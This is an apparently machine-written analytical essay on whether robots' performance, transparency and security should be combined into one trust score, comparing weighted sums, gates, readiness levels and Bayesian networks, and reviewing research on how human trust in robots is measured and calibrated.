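$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

*Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems* (2026) uses this form to rate the outputs of unconventional computing hardware. The total stays between 0 and 1, rises whenever one of the qualities improves, and takes very little computing. These properties suit a device that has to rate each output immediately, but speed matters less to a hospital that takes months to decide on a purchase.

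The weights set how many points of one factor offset a point of another. Under the first set, one point of performance is worth three points of security, so robot A's 15-point lead in performance offsets 45 points of security. Its 10-point lead in transparency offsets another 10. The total of 55 is slightly more than robot B's 50-point lead in security. If the weight on transparency stays at 0.2, robot A wins whenever the weight on performance is above about 0.585. A manager could defend either 0.5 or 0.6, and the measurements can't be used to determine which is right.

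A lead of 0.01 is also well within the measurement error. If robot A completed 190 of 200 deliveries, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 91% to 97%. A true rate of 93% would lower its total to 0.758, below robot B's.

The result also depends on the scales. Suppose the hospital regards a 50% success rate as worthless and rescales performance so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. Robot A then scores 0.90 for performance and robot B 0.60. Under the second set of weights, which had favoured robot B, robot A now wins by 0.67 to 0.65. A weight of 0.5 for performance therefore means little unless the hospital also states which results count as 0 and 1.

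Sometimes a buyer can rank robots without weights. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) ranks one autonomous system above another only if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. In its example, four vehicles near a pedestrian differ in distance and viewing angle. One vehicle is closest and has the best angle, but two others are incomparable because one is closer and the other has the better angle. Robots A and B are incomparable in the same way. A third robot with scores of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60 would rank below robot B under any positive weights, so the hospital could drop it before agreeing on weights.

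### ROBOGATE's confidence score

ROBOGATE, the system Kim used to search for a simulated arm's failures, also gives each control policy a confidence score from 0 to 100. All five parts of the score concern performance or safety, so it does not measure transparency or security.

| Part of the score | Points available | How a policy earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30 | In proportion to success, with full points from 92% |
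| Collisions | 25 | All 25 for no collisions, otherwise none |
| Time per attempt | 20 | By staying close to a baseline time |
| Difficult cases | 15 | In proportion to success on them |
| Change from the baseline | 10 | By matching the baseline's success rate |

A single collision caps the total at 75, and further collisions carry no additional penalty. The original version of the GR00T N1.6 policy had collisions in 8 of 68 scenarios and the SmolVLA policy had them in 66, but both scored 1.

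The score also shows the problem that can arise when points from one factor make up for points lost on another. The fine-tuned version of GR00T N1.6 described earlier missed the object every time and failed every industrial task. It still scored 49 because it hit nothing and finished each attempt quickly, although its speed was useless without success. A hand-written program that succeeded every time scored 76, only one point more than a policy could get after a collision.

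Those two scores are hard to reconcile with Kim's published rules. Under those rules, a policy that never succeeds should get at most 45 points, 25 for avoiding collisions and 20 for timing, while one that always succeeds without a collision should get at least 80, even with no points for timing. Anyone who wanted to use the score would have to ask how Kim calculated it.

ROBOGATE has a separate pass-or-fail test. To pass, a policy must succeed in at least 92% of attempts, have no collisions, drop the object in at most 3% of attempts, and stay within set limits for time and missed grasps. The policy that scored 49 fails because it does not meet all five conditions. Kim argues that the scores are still useful for telling failing policies apart, since only some of them avoid collisions. The scores may help a developer choose which policy to improve, but a factory manager should look at the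 pass-or-fail result first.

### Gates

A gate is a minimum score that one factor must reach, regardless of the other scores. If the hospital requires at least 0.5 for security, it rejects robot A under either set of weights. Using a gate assumes that nothing can make up for a score below the minimum. This is reasonable for a robot whose drawer strangers can open, because faster deliveries do not protect a patient whose medicine is stolen.

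Yang and colleagues set a gate beside a weighted score. They divide the robot's work into combinations of conditions and calculate two things. The score is the average success rate, weighted by how often each combination occurs. The gate requires the lower confidence limit on success to reach a fixed threshold in every safety-critical combination:

$$\min_{s \in \text{critical}} \text{lower limit}(p_s) \ge \tau.$$

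In their hypothetical example, a warehouse robot succeeds in 96% of all episodes but only 78% of those with both low light and partly hidden shelves. That combination makes up 5% of the work, so the failures barely affect the average. The robot still doesn't pass the gate, because 78% is below the 90% threshold. The team can then collect more data, improve the lighting, or bar the robot from those shelves.

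The weighted score can also fall even if the robot has not changed, as in the earlier example when more of the hospital robot's trips were crowded. An engineer who saw only the average might then look for a fault in the robot.

Using several gates raises the chance of rejecting a good robot. If each of six gates wrongly rejects a good robot 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the six together reject about 26% of good robots. Using lower confidence limits makes the gates even stricter. Robot B resisted seven of ten attacks, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 40% to 89%, so it would also fail if the hospital required the lower limit to reach 50%. This interval is only a rough guide because the red team did not choose its goals at random. The hospital would need more attack tests to tell whether robot B was good enough.

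It also needs a rule for missing results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which concerns software agents, calls a task trusted only if it passes four separate checks, and treats a missing verdict as a failure on the checks that need one. The same rule would suit the hospital. If nobody had attacked a robot, its security would be unknown, and a buyer who left security out of the average would be assuming it was as good as the other factors.

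A pass doesn't show how close the robot came to failing. Yang and colleagues describe a robot that may take unsafe actions in at most 1% of episodes and has 100 milliseconds to complete each control cycle. At release, the upper bound on its share of episodes with unsafe actions was 0.61%, and its slowest 1% of cycles took at least 60 milliseconds. Later the figures were 0.85% and 88 milliseconds. The robot passed both times but was much closer to both limits the second time. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting each margin separately, because a percentage and a number of milliseconds can't be meaningfully compared to find the smaller margin.

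For monitoring robots in use, they do combine several signals, by dividing each signal's excess over its limit by that limit and taking the largest result. If the cycle time reached 128 milliseconds against a limit of 100, the index would be 0.28. This avoids one of the problems with averaging, that a good signal can cancel a bad one. But the index stays at zero until a signal crosses its limit, so it gives no early warning, and it covers only the signals the engineers chose to include.

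### Graded levels

Graded levels combine a set of requirements into one label. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes six levels for robots. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the evidence supports | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No substantiated claim | A manufacturer's video of one successful delivery |
| T1 | Narrow, predefined behaviour within physical limits, under continuous supervision | Slow trips along one corridor with a porter alongside |
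| T2 | Selected skills, with a person ready to take over | Riding the lift alone, with a porter on call |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, including asking for help in time | Whole deliveries at night |
| T4 | Several tasks, with foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help | Medicines, samples and linen, with a safe response if the network fails |
| T5 | A claim that people keep valid as the robot, its tasks and its surroundings change | Continued service through updates and moves to new wards |

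An assessor considers five dimensions: capability, safety, the dependability of the whole system, the strength of the evidence, and how well people govern the robot in use. The overall level cannot exceed that of the least well-supported safety-critical dimension. Transparency and security are not separate dimensions, which makes the scheme harder to apply to Nahavandi's list.

A level applies to a particular robot doing a particular task under stated conditions. The hospital robot might reach T3 for night deliveries but only T1 at visiting time. It can also lose a level, for example if the supporting evidence expires or an incident remains unresolved. These rules are sensible. A buyer who sees "T3" in an advertisement should ask which task it covers.

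The main weakness is that the levels have no numerical thresholds. The survey leaves those to standards for each field of use and says that the scheme is not a certification. Until such standards exist, one assessor could accept a 90% success rate for T3 and another could demand 99%. Levels also discard detail. If the hospital labelled a robot "medium" when all its scores were from 0.5 to 0.8, robot B would get the same label as a robot that scored 0.5 on everything.

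Averaging such labels would be a mistake, as with the transparency grades, because the steps between them may not be equal. The same objection applies to DiLuoffo and Michalson's suggestion to convert the first five Common Criteria levels into numbers between 0 and 1.

### Bayesian networks

DiLuoffo and Michalson considered several ways of combining measurements before choosing Bayesian networks. One was TRAM (trust, resilience and agility), a 2016 model by Cho, Hurley and Xu. By their account, it describes a system's trustworthiness with four values: the degree of threat, perceived trust, resilience and agility. Trust covers security and dependability, while resilience covers fault tolerance, recovery and reconfiguration. The metrics run from 0 to 1, and a diagram called a Petri net shows how measurements, assessments and threats affect one another.

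Resilience is a useful addition to Nahavandi's list, because two robots may be equally easy to attack, but one might return to service within ten minutes and the other only after two days. Perceived trust is less suitable, because people's opinion of a system is not evidence of how well it works. DiLuoffo and Michalson also object that the model is presented as assessing hardware and software without an explanation of how, and that an ordinary Petri net cannot use evidence to revise uncertain beliefs.

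A Bayesian network can. Each node in the network stands for something uncertain, and arrows usually run from causes to effects. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it, and a table gives its probabilities for each combination of their values. The probability of any complete set of values is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

DiLuoffo and Michalson propose measuring the whole system, its hardware, its software, the robustness of its AI, and its suppliers. They illustrate this with a cheap hobbyist circuit board and one from an established American manufacturer. Trust in each board depends on a five-level hardware rating and a four-level supplier rating. If an assessor learns that the supplier is unsatisfactory, the estimated trust in the board falls. Evidence about the board also changes the estimates for its hardware and supplier.

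This is an outline rather than a working method. They rate the second board higher partly by intuition and leave the definition of the metrics to future research. As described earlier, their formula for each metric also wrongly raises the score when an attack is more likely. Multiplying the five metrics' probabilities gives only the probability of a particular combination of ratings. To be useful for assessing the robot, the network needs to include an observable outcome, such as whether the next delivery is safe.

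In a small invented network for the hospital robot, the chance of a safe delivery depends on whether the robot has a faulty sensor and whether an attacker has compromised it. The chance of a faulty sensor is 5% and the chance of a compromise is 1%, and the two are independent.

| Faulty sensor | Compromised | Chance that the next delivery is safe |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 99% |
| Yes | No | 90% |
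| No | Yes | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 30% |

Weighting the four rows by their probabilities gives a 98.0% chance of a safe delivery. Now suppose a network monitor raises an alarm. It does this for 90% of compromised robots and 5% of others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the robot is compromised becomes

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 15.4\%.$$

The chance of a safe delivery falls to 89.5%. A technician then finds that the robot's software does not match the manufacturer's copy, which happens with 80% of compromised robots and 0.1% of others. If errors in this check and in the alarm are independent, the chance that the robot is compromised is now 99.3%, and the chance of a safe delivery is about 40%. The hospital should stop the robot, although its record of completed deliveries has not changed.

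The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. Suppose there had been no alarm or software check, but the robot had made one unsafe delivery. The probability of a compromise would rise from 1% to about 30%, and that of a faulty sensor from 5% to 26%. If the technician then found a faulty sensor, the probability of a compromise would drop to about 7%, because the fault would be enough to explain the unsafe delivery. A weighted sum cannot represent how finding one cause makes another less likely.

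The accuracy of the answers depends on the probabilities used, and the chance of an attack is particularly hard to estimate. If the initial estimate had been 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance of a safe delivery given only the alarm would have been 97.5%. If it had been 5%, the chance would have been about 70%. Three assessors who started with these different estimates could therefore reach very different decisions using the same network and the same alarm.

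Large networks also need a lot of numbers. If five metrics with five levels each all pointed to one node, its table would need 3,125 rows. DiLuoffo and Michalson limit the number of parents for this reason. Few hospitals could fill in even a 100-row table from their own records, so experts would guess most of the entries.

### Why the factors depend on one another

A weighted sum treats the factors as if each kept its value when another changed. This is often false for robots.

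A successful attack makes a reliability figure invalid. The 1,000 failure-free hours in the earlier example supported an upper limit of 0.003 failures an hour because the robot was running the manufacturer's software. If an attacker replaces that software, those hours are no longer evidence about the robot in the corridor. Robot A's performance score of 0.95 has the same weakness, because it describes the robot before an attack and the red team showed that attacks on Robot A usually succeed.

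Repairing a security flaw can also invalidate performance results. Suppose robot A's manufacturer releases an update that raises its security score from 0.20 to 0.60. Its total under the first set of weights rises to 0.85, and it passes the security gate. But the 0.95 for performance came from the old software, and nobody has yet tested the new version's deliveries. Repeating a 1,000-hour reliability test would take one robot about six weeks, running continuously. In the meantime, the hospital would have to use the old version with its known flaws, use the new one with little testing, or send porters.

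An update can be dangerous even if it seems unrelated to driving. Yang and colleagues imagine a camera update that leaves a robot's success rate at 96% but lengthens its slowest control cycles from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past the 100-millisecond limit. They would restrict the robot's movements, halt the update and restore the last approved version. That is sound advice for an ordinary update, but if the update had fixed a security flaw, restoring the earlier version would bring the flaw back.

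*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends working out which claims a change affects, so that a small change needs only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's core behaviour may need a new evaluation. Engineers can make this easier by adding safeguards that are independent of the learned policy, such as mechanical limits. Yang and colleagues suggest counting the critical hazards that have such a safeguard. If six of the hospital robot's eight critical hazards have one, retraining the policy mainly calls for new evidence about the other two. The six safeguards would need new tests if someone changed them or the sensors they use.

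Transparency can help or harm security. A log of routes and stops would help investigators reconstruct an accident, but a thief could use it to learn when medicines pass an unwatched stairwell. Removing the log would make the theft harder to plan, but it would also make an intrusion harder to discover. Yang and colleagues recommend giving people access according to their role. Anyone scoring transparency should therefore specify who can see what, since publishing everything might earn the highest score and leave the robot less secure.

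A Bayesian network can represent all these links, but only if someone thinks to include them. The small network above has no arrow from the software update to the sensor fault, so it can't account for an update that makes the sensor fail.

### Whether the combined scores predict anything

A combined score is useful for deciding on deployment if robots with higher scores later cause less harm or do their work better. None of the robot schemes described here has evidence of this. Kim tested the arm policies only in simulation and did not compare their confidence scores with later accidents or factory output. Kim's risk model did predict simulated failures better than guessing, but it is separate from the confidence score. Yang and colleagues illustrate their score and gate with hypothetical figures, and the T0 to T5 levels have no thresholds to test. DiLuoffo and Michalson have not yet defined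 their metrics, and they mention no comparison with outcomes in their summary of TRAM.

*Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of such a check, though for an AI model's answers about physical scenes rather than for robots. It combines eight measurements into a trust score. One version uses weights that the researchers chose by hand and fixed before the test, and another learns the weights from separate data. The researchers discard the least trusted answers, measure the accuracy of the rest, and repeat this with slightly altered weights. If small alterations changed the results a lot, the choice of weights would be hard to defend.

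The same check would be much slower for robots. Hospitals would have to score their robots before using them, record what happened and see whether the scores had predicted it. If 40 hospitals took part for a year and a robot seriously injured someone once in every 20 hospital-years, the study would record about two injuries, far too few to choose between two sets of weights. Near misses and failed deliveries are more common, so counting them would give an answer sooner, but a score that predicted failed deliveries might not predict injuries.

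### One number or several

The best argument for a single number is that people have to make decisions. A hospital with 20 bids cannot easily compare 20 tables, and it must accept or reject each robot. Any choice between two robots implies a view about how much performance is worth giving up for security. Writing down the weights lets others challenge that view. If the hospital does this before it sees the results, a manager can't later adjust the weights to favour a preferred supplier.

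But the single number doesn't show why a robot did well or badly. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* keeps its four results separate because different failures call for different responses. This applies to robots too, since better navigation helps a robot that gets lost but not one that strangers can open, which needs a better lock. A single number also gives manufacturers a reason to improve whatever is cheapest. Under the first set of weights, robot A would gain as much from a 0.15 rise in its transparency score as from the same rise in its security score, and a new screen might cost much less than new locks and software.

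*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason for keeping measurements separate. Space agencies commonly rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. The group, which included staff from NASA and the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory, argues that trust needs its own scale alongside this one because autonomy transfers authority from people to a machine. It also notes that two space missions may tolerate different risks of failure. If so, no single set of weights could suit both, and the same is probably true of a hospital's linen deliveries and its urgent blood samples.

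The case for separate scores seems stronger, at least until someone shows that a combined score predicts outcomes. The hospital can still reach a clear decision by setting required thresholds in advance for the factors it will not compromise on. It can then rank the robots that pass by a weighted sum, and check whether the ranking holds under reasonable changes to the weights. Whatever it decides, it should publish the separate scores with their intervals, test conditions and software versions.

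In the example, robot B passes the security gate of 0.5 and robot A does not, so the hospital would not need the weights. Robot A's manufacturer could see from the separate scores that security was the problem. If it fixed the flaws, the hospital would have to repeat the attacks and the visiting-time deliveries on the new version before comparing the two robots again.

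## Whether the measured factors match the trust people place in robots

The supervisor who watches Robot B all day has probably never seen its scores, even if it passed the hospital's security gate. She still trusts it to some degree, based on what she has seen it do, what colleagues have told her and how she feels about machines in general. To find out whether Nahavandi's factors are closely related to her trust, researchers have to measure that trust separately from the robot.

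### How researchers measure trust

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Two well-known ones are the Checklist for Trust in Automation by Jian and colleagues (2000) and Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, which is specific to robots. A 14-item version of Schaefer's scale is short enough to repeat during an experiment. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) used it at several points to follow how trust rose and fell.

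If the hospital supervisor's answers average 72 out of 100 in March and 60 in April, her trust has probably fallen. But a score of 72 doesn't mean she expects the robot to complete 72% of its deliveries, so subtracting the robot's success rate from her score wouldn't show whether she trusts the robot too much.

Some questionnaires divide trust into parts. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust asks people to rate how reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent a robot seems. Nahavandi's list covers reliability, competence and transparency, but has nothing like ethics or benevolence. The questionnaire has no scale for security.

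*A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) describes several weaknesses of questionnaires. People may give the answers they think the experimenter wants. They also report more trust in an imagined situation than they would show if they had something to lose. Most studies give the questionnaire only once, after the experiment, so they miss any changes in trust during it.

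Researchers can instead observe behaviour, such as whether a person takes over from the robot, follows its advice or gives it another task. This avoids biased answers, but the researcher has to infer trust from reliance, and a supervisor may stop the robot because a bed is coming rather than because they distrust it. Some researchers also record heart rate, eye movements or brain activity. Naderi and colleagues call these measures promising but hard to interpret, because the link between bodily signals and trust is complex.

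### Updating trust after each success or failure

A model can estimate trust in the periods between questionnaires. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) presents one for people supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot could try to pick up an object alone or ask for help. If it chose to try alone, the supervisor could let it continue or take over before the attempt.

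The model treats trust as a hidden state that is either high or low, and tracks the probability $b$ that it is high. Leaving out the difficulty of the task and the robot's own choice of action, which the full model includes, the rule is

$$b_{t+1} = s_E\, b_t + g_E\,(1 - b_t).$$

Here $E$ is the supervisor's latest experience, good or bad. After that experience, $s_E$ is the probability that high trust stays high, and $g_E$ is the probability that low trust becomes high.

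Suppose, for the hospital supervisor, that $s$ is 0.95 and $g$ is 0.30 after a success, while $s$ is 0.60 and $g$ is 0.05 after a failure. These figures are invented. If she starts with a 50% chance of high trust and the robot succeeds, the new probability is

$$0.95 \times 0.50 + 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.625.$$

If it then fails, the probability falls to

$$0.60 \times 0.625 + 0.05 \times 0.375 \approx 0.39.$$

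After a success followed by a failure, the person is less likely to trust the robot than she was at the start. If the failure came first, the probability that she trusts it would fall to 0.325 and then recover to 0.51. The robot's success rate is 50% in both cases, so a model of this kind can produce different levels of trust from the same measured performance.

Mangalindan and colleagues estimated the real probabilities from their participants' choices. Most participants were more likely to take over when the model estimated that their trust was low, especially if obstacles were in the way of the object. The robot could raise trust by asking for help with these harder objects. The model's estimates, which were based only on behaviour, agreed with the participants' trust ratings. This is encouraging because supervisors can't fill in a questionnaire after every delivery.

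One assumption looks doubtful, however. The model counts every takeover as a bad experience with the robot, because the person presumably expected it to fail. If a supervisor took over out of caution when the robot would have succeeded, the model's estimate of her trust would fall even if her opinion had not changed.

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) modeled trust on a continuous scale and fitted separate coefficients for good and poor performance, so that trust could fall faster than it rose. They used data from 51 people who supervised a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. They also grouped people whose trust responded in similar ways, so that a new supervisor might need to answer only a few questions before the model could estimate their trust.

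It is hard to say which trust model is best. In *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) point out that researchers build most models for one kind of robot or one kind of work, and have no common scale for comparing their accuracy. A hospital that borrowed a model from a search task would have to refit it to its own staff.

### What the meta-analyses found

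Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled results from earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. Of the 29 empirical papers they collected, ten had usable correlations and 11 had usable experiments. They sorted the influences on trust into robot, human and environmental factors, and divided the robot factors into performance (such as reliability and false alarms) and attributes (such as personality, closeness and resemblance to a human).

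Hancock and colleagues updated the analysis in 2021, and the last column of the table gives their results as Kalluri reports them. A correlation, $r$, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The experimental effect, $d$, is the difference between two groups' average trust, in standard deviations. The number of studies is in brackets.

| Factor | 2011, correlation | 2011, experiments | 2021, correlation |
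|---|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) | 0.60 (66) |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) | 0.45 (24) |
| Human factors | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) | 0.27 for ability (12), 0.22 for other characteristics (19) |
| Environmental factors | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) | 0.27 for the team (8), 0.17 for the task (13) |

Performance has the largest effect in every column, which supports Nahavandi's decision to put it first. The 2011 experimental figure comes from only two studies, but they found similar effects, and the update has far more evidence.

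The size of the correlation is less certain. The 2011 figure for performance has a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.43, and the later figure is well above that range. Sampling error explained only about 3% of the variation between the early studies' correlations, so the effect of performance on trust probably depends a good deal on the robot, the task and how researchers measured performance and trust. Kalluri says in one place that the update covers 69 studies and in another that it covers 142. The larger number is the sum of the six categories, so it may count some studies more than once.

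Even a correlation of 0.60 between performance and trust is too weak for a performance score to measure one person's trust. At that level, performance accounts for 36% of the variation in trust, and predictions based on it have errors about 80% as large as those from guessing the average every time.

The findings on human factors changed more between the two analyses. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues found little evidence that these factors mattered, but attributed this to the small number of studies. The update found modest correlations. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), the update also identified two new human factors: how well people expect the robot to perform and how satisfied they are with the interaction. Both are hard to classify as human factors, since a robot that works well tends to raise both.

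Neither set of results gives a reliable figure for transparency alone. Kalluri lists a correlation of 0.45 each for transparency, warmth and communication, but this appears to be the overall figure for robot attributes repeated three times. Rezaei Khavas places transparency among the performance factors. Neither analysis has a category for security, and none of the search terms Hancock and colleagues list for the first analysis concern it.

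The 2011 results also say little about reliance, because nearly all the evidence came from questionnaires.

### How trust responds to failure

Naderi and colleagues studied how 30 participants' trust in a four-legged robot changed. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall that the participant was building. In the other, it went to a storage area and counted the bricks left there. When it succeeded, it showed a happy face and gave a brief confirmation. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

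Trust rose after successes and dropped sharply after failures. The robot's apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task, although the robot had not become any better at either. Most of the recovery came from questions about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly. Participants seem to have partly distinguished the robot's politeness from its competence, which a supervisor could not do from the total score alone.

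The timing of a failure affects trust, but its apparent effect can depend on how trust is measured. In their study of remotely operated robots, Desai and colleagues used the area under the trust curve, which adds up trust over a whole session. Suppose the hospital supervisor rates her trust after each of four deliveries. If the robot fails on the first, her ratings might be 40, 60, 70 and 80. If it fails on the last, they might be 80, 85, 90 and 50. The early failure gives a higher final rating (80 against 50), but the late failure gives a higher average (76 against 62.5). An experimenter who used only a final questionnaire would conclude that late failures do more harm, while one who used the area could conclude the reverse.

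According to Kalluri, Desai and colleagues found in 2013 that operators adjusted their trust to a robot's observed reliability within about 20 interactions, though their accuracy depended on how clear the feedback was. Kalluri's one-sentence summary gives no sample size or margin of error, so the number is only a rough guide. If that figure applied to the hospital robot, the supervisor could form a fair idea of its everyday success rate in half a day.

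She could not learn about rare failures that way. After 20 deliveries without a failure, the 3/T rule gives an upper limit of about 15% on the failure rate per delivery. A robot that seriously malfunctions once in 1,000 hours will nearly always show no such malfunction over so short a period. Personal experience is therefore a reasonable basis for judging competence but a very poor one for judging reliability over months, so the hospital would have to give her the test results.

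People also judge a robot by what they can see for themselves. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, participants rated their trust in a robot that assessed threats on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged about 4 when the robot's verdict matched the visible danger and about 2.5 when it did not. This is sensible if the visible signs are reliable. But a robot with better sensors than a person is most useful when it detects a danger the person can't see, which is when people would trust it less.

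### When people follow a robot they should doubt

People sometimes keep following a robot after it fails. The best-known warning about this is Robinette and colleagues' *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). Naderi and colleagues contrast research in which faulty navigation made people less willing to follow a robot's guidance with research on emergency evacuations, in which people under pressure sometimes followed unreliable robots.

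The evacuation results show misplaced reliance more clearly than misplaced trust. Someone in a smoky corridor may think the robot has only a 40% chance of leading them to an exit and still follow it, because they expect their own guess to be worse. To distinguish trust from reliance, experimenters would need to ask people how likely they thought the robot was to be right, and make sure they knew of another way out.

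Transparency might be expected to help people notice when a robot is wrong. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, tested this with 176 people, who watched online videos of a family healthcare robot. In the videos, the robot told a fictional user to take medication at 4 p.m., although the user remembered the time as 5 p.m. Wang and colleagues varied two things:

- The more transparent robot gave an explanation and system records when the user questioned it, while the less transparent one only stated the time.
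- The more sociable robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and used gestures, while the less sociable one gave only the necessary information.

Each participant saw one of the four combinations and then answered as if they were the user.

Neither people's decisions nor any of their five trust ratings differed significantly between the four groups. Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) followed the robot. They reported much the same trust as those who went by the user's memory, rating the robot's performance only slightly higher, at 4.68 against 4.25 out of 7, and this difference was not significant.

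Transparency may have had a useful effect even though the difference was not significant. Among the people who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the more transparent robot and 73% followed the less transparent one. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from 25 percentage points fewer people following the transparent robot to 3 points more. Ratings of the robots' transparency did not differ significantly either, so participants may not have seen the robot that showed its records as more open.

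The explanation changed what people believed had happened. With the less transparent robot, 50% blamed the user, for example for misremembering, and about 5% thought someone else had changed the information. With the more transparent robot, those figures were 22% and 35%. Transparency can therefore change how people understand a problem without measurably changing their overall trust, so a general trust questionnaire would have missed this effect.

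Wang and colleagues see signs of overtrust in the results. That conclusion is uncertain because the participants never learned which time was right. If the robot's records were correct 95% of the time and people's memories 80% of the time, following the robot would usually be the better choice. The evidence for overtrust is stronger among the 35 participants who suspected a fault in the robot, because 16 of them still took its advice.

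Videos are also a poor substitute for a physical robot. Rezaei Khavas reports that people are more willing to trust and obey a robot that is physically present, even when its commands are irrational, which suggests that the study might understate reliance. But people tend to claim more trust when they risk nothing, which suggests that the study might overstate it.

### Whether a security breach changes trust

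The closest evidence on security comes from the same experiment, in which people who suspected interference relied on the robot much less than those who blamed the user. Of the 35 who thought someone else had changed the robot's information, 12 (34%, 95% interval 21% to 51%) still followed its advice, compared with 55 of the 63 (87%) who blamed the user. Those 12 would have taken medication at a time they thought someone had altered.

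Wang and colleagues did not test a security breach. They also did not assign people to suspect interference, so those who already distrusted the robot may have thought of it more readily. Most suspected something innocent, such as a child playing with the settings or a partner editing the wrong reminder. Only one of the 176 gave a security weakness, a poor password, as the most likely cause. Wang and colleagues also note that researchers have seldom discussed social robots as possible security threats in home healthcare.

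A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether security affects trust. Supervisors could watch the same robot complete the same deliveries, and the experimenters could then tell a random half that an attacker had changed its route the week before. Later they could tell some of that half that the manufacturer had fixed the flaw and that a new red team had failed to repeat the attack. If trust stayed just as low after the repair, people would be responding more to the incident than to the robot's current security. Without such results, security has the weakest support of Nahavandi's three groups of factors as an influence on trust.

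### Comparing trust with what the robot can do

To score calibration, testers measure a person's trust and the robot's success in the same situations. The simplest way to measure trust is to ask the person to forecast the robot's success rate. Suppose the supervisor expects the hospital robot to complete 85 of its next 100 deliveries in quiet corridors and 90 of the next 100 in crowded ones, perhaps because she assumes it is more careful near people. It completes 94 and 71, so she underestimates it by 9 percentage points in quiet corridors and overestimates it by 19 in crowded ones.

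Testers score reliance differently, by sorting each delivery according to what she did and what the robot would have done. These are invented results for 100 deliveries through crowded corridors:

| | Robot would succeed | Robot would fail |
|---|---|---|
| She lets it act | 62: right to rely | 18: relied too much |
| She takes over | 9: relied too little | 11: right to take over |

She made the right choice in 73 cases. Researchers often call the 18 cases misuse and the nine cases disuse. The bottom row is hard to fill in outside a simulator, because once she takes over, nobody sees what the robot would have done.

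Both mistakes count equally in the 73%, but Mangalindan and colleagues weighted them differently. Their participants gained 3 points for relying on the robot when it succeeded, lost 4 for relying on it when it failed, and got nothing for taking over. By those rules, the supervisor scores 62 × 3 − 18 × 4, or 114 points. Letting the robot act every time would have scored 97, so stepping in gained her 17 points.

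The same rules show when relying on the robot is worthwhile. If $p$ is its chance of success, letting it act is better than taking over when

$$3p - 4(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%.$$

The robot succeeds in 71% of crowded deliveries. If the supervisor couldn't tell good trips from bad ones, she would do best to let it act on all of them. Letting it act on a random 71% would score less, about 69 points. Researchers therefore can't detect overtrust just by checking whether people rely on a robot more often than it succeeds. If a failed delivery lost 40 points instead of 4, because it might injure someone, the robot would need a success rate of about 93% to justify relying on it. The supervisor should then rely on it in quiet corridors, where it succeeds 94% of the time, and take over in every crowd.

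The level of trust alone does not show whether the trust is deserved. Kalluri simulated several human-robot teams and found the highest average trust, 73.2, in the team with the unreliable robot, which completed only 33.4% of its tasks. The people in these teams were software agents following Kalluri's rules, so the result is not evidence about real workers. But it illustrates why a company cannot show that its robots deserve trust just by reporting that trust in them is rising.

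### Measure, cause or justification

As explained at the start, Nahavandi's factors can't measure trust as a person's attitude. The apology experiment gives another reason, since people came to trust the robot more although it had not improved.

It is more plausible that the factors cause trust. The evidence is good for performance, which has the strongest correlation with trust in both meta-analyses and changes people's ratings within a single session. If the hospital wanted to predict whether its staff would accept robot B, it could sensibly start with the robot's success rate. However, people respond to performance as they perceive it. The evidence for transparency is mixed, and transparency may mainly affect what people understand. There is hardly any evidence that security affects trust.

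The list fits better with the charitable reading mentioned at the start, that the factors justify trust. An exposed port is a reason to trust a robot less, whether or not anyone knows about it. On this reading, a weak correlation between the factors and people's attitudes is no objection, because people may be trusting the wrong robots. But testing whether a factor justifies trust requires records of deliveries and accidents.

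People's trust matches the measured factors when they have seen the relevant evidence. Hancock and colleagues mention SWORD, an armed robot that the U.S. military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to work safely. Its poor performance caused their distrust and seems to have justified it.

The measured factors and people's trust differ when people can't see the evidence, as is usually the case with security. If the hospital had bought robot A, its supervisor could have watched a thousand good deliveries and never learned that the red team had reached eight of its ten goals. Seeing the team's report would give her good reason to trust the robot less, and she probably would.
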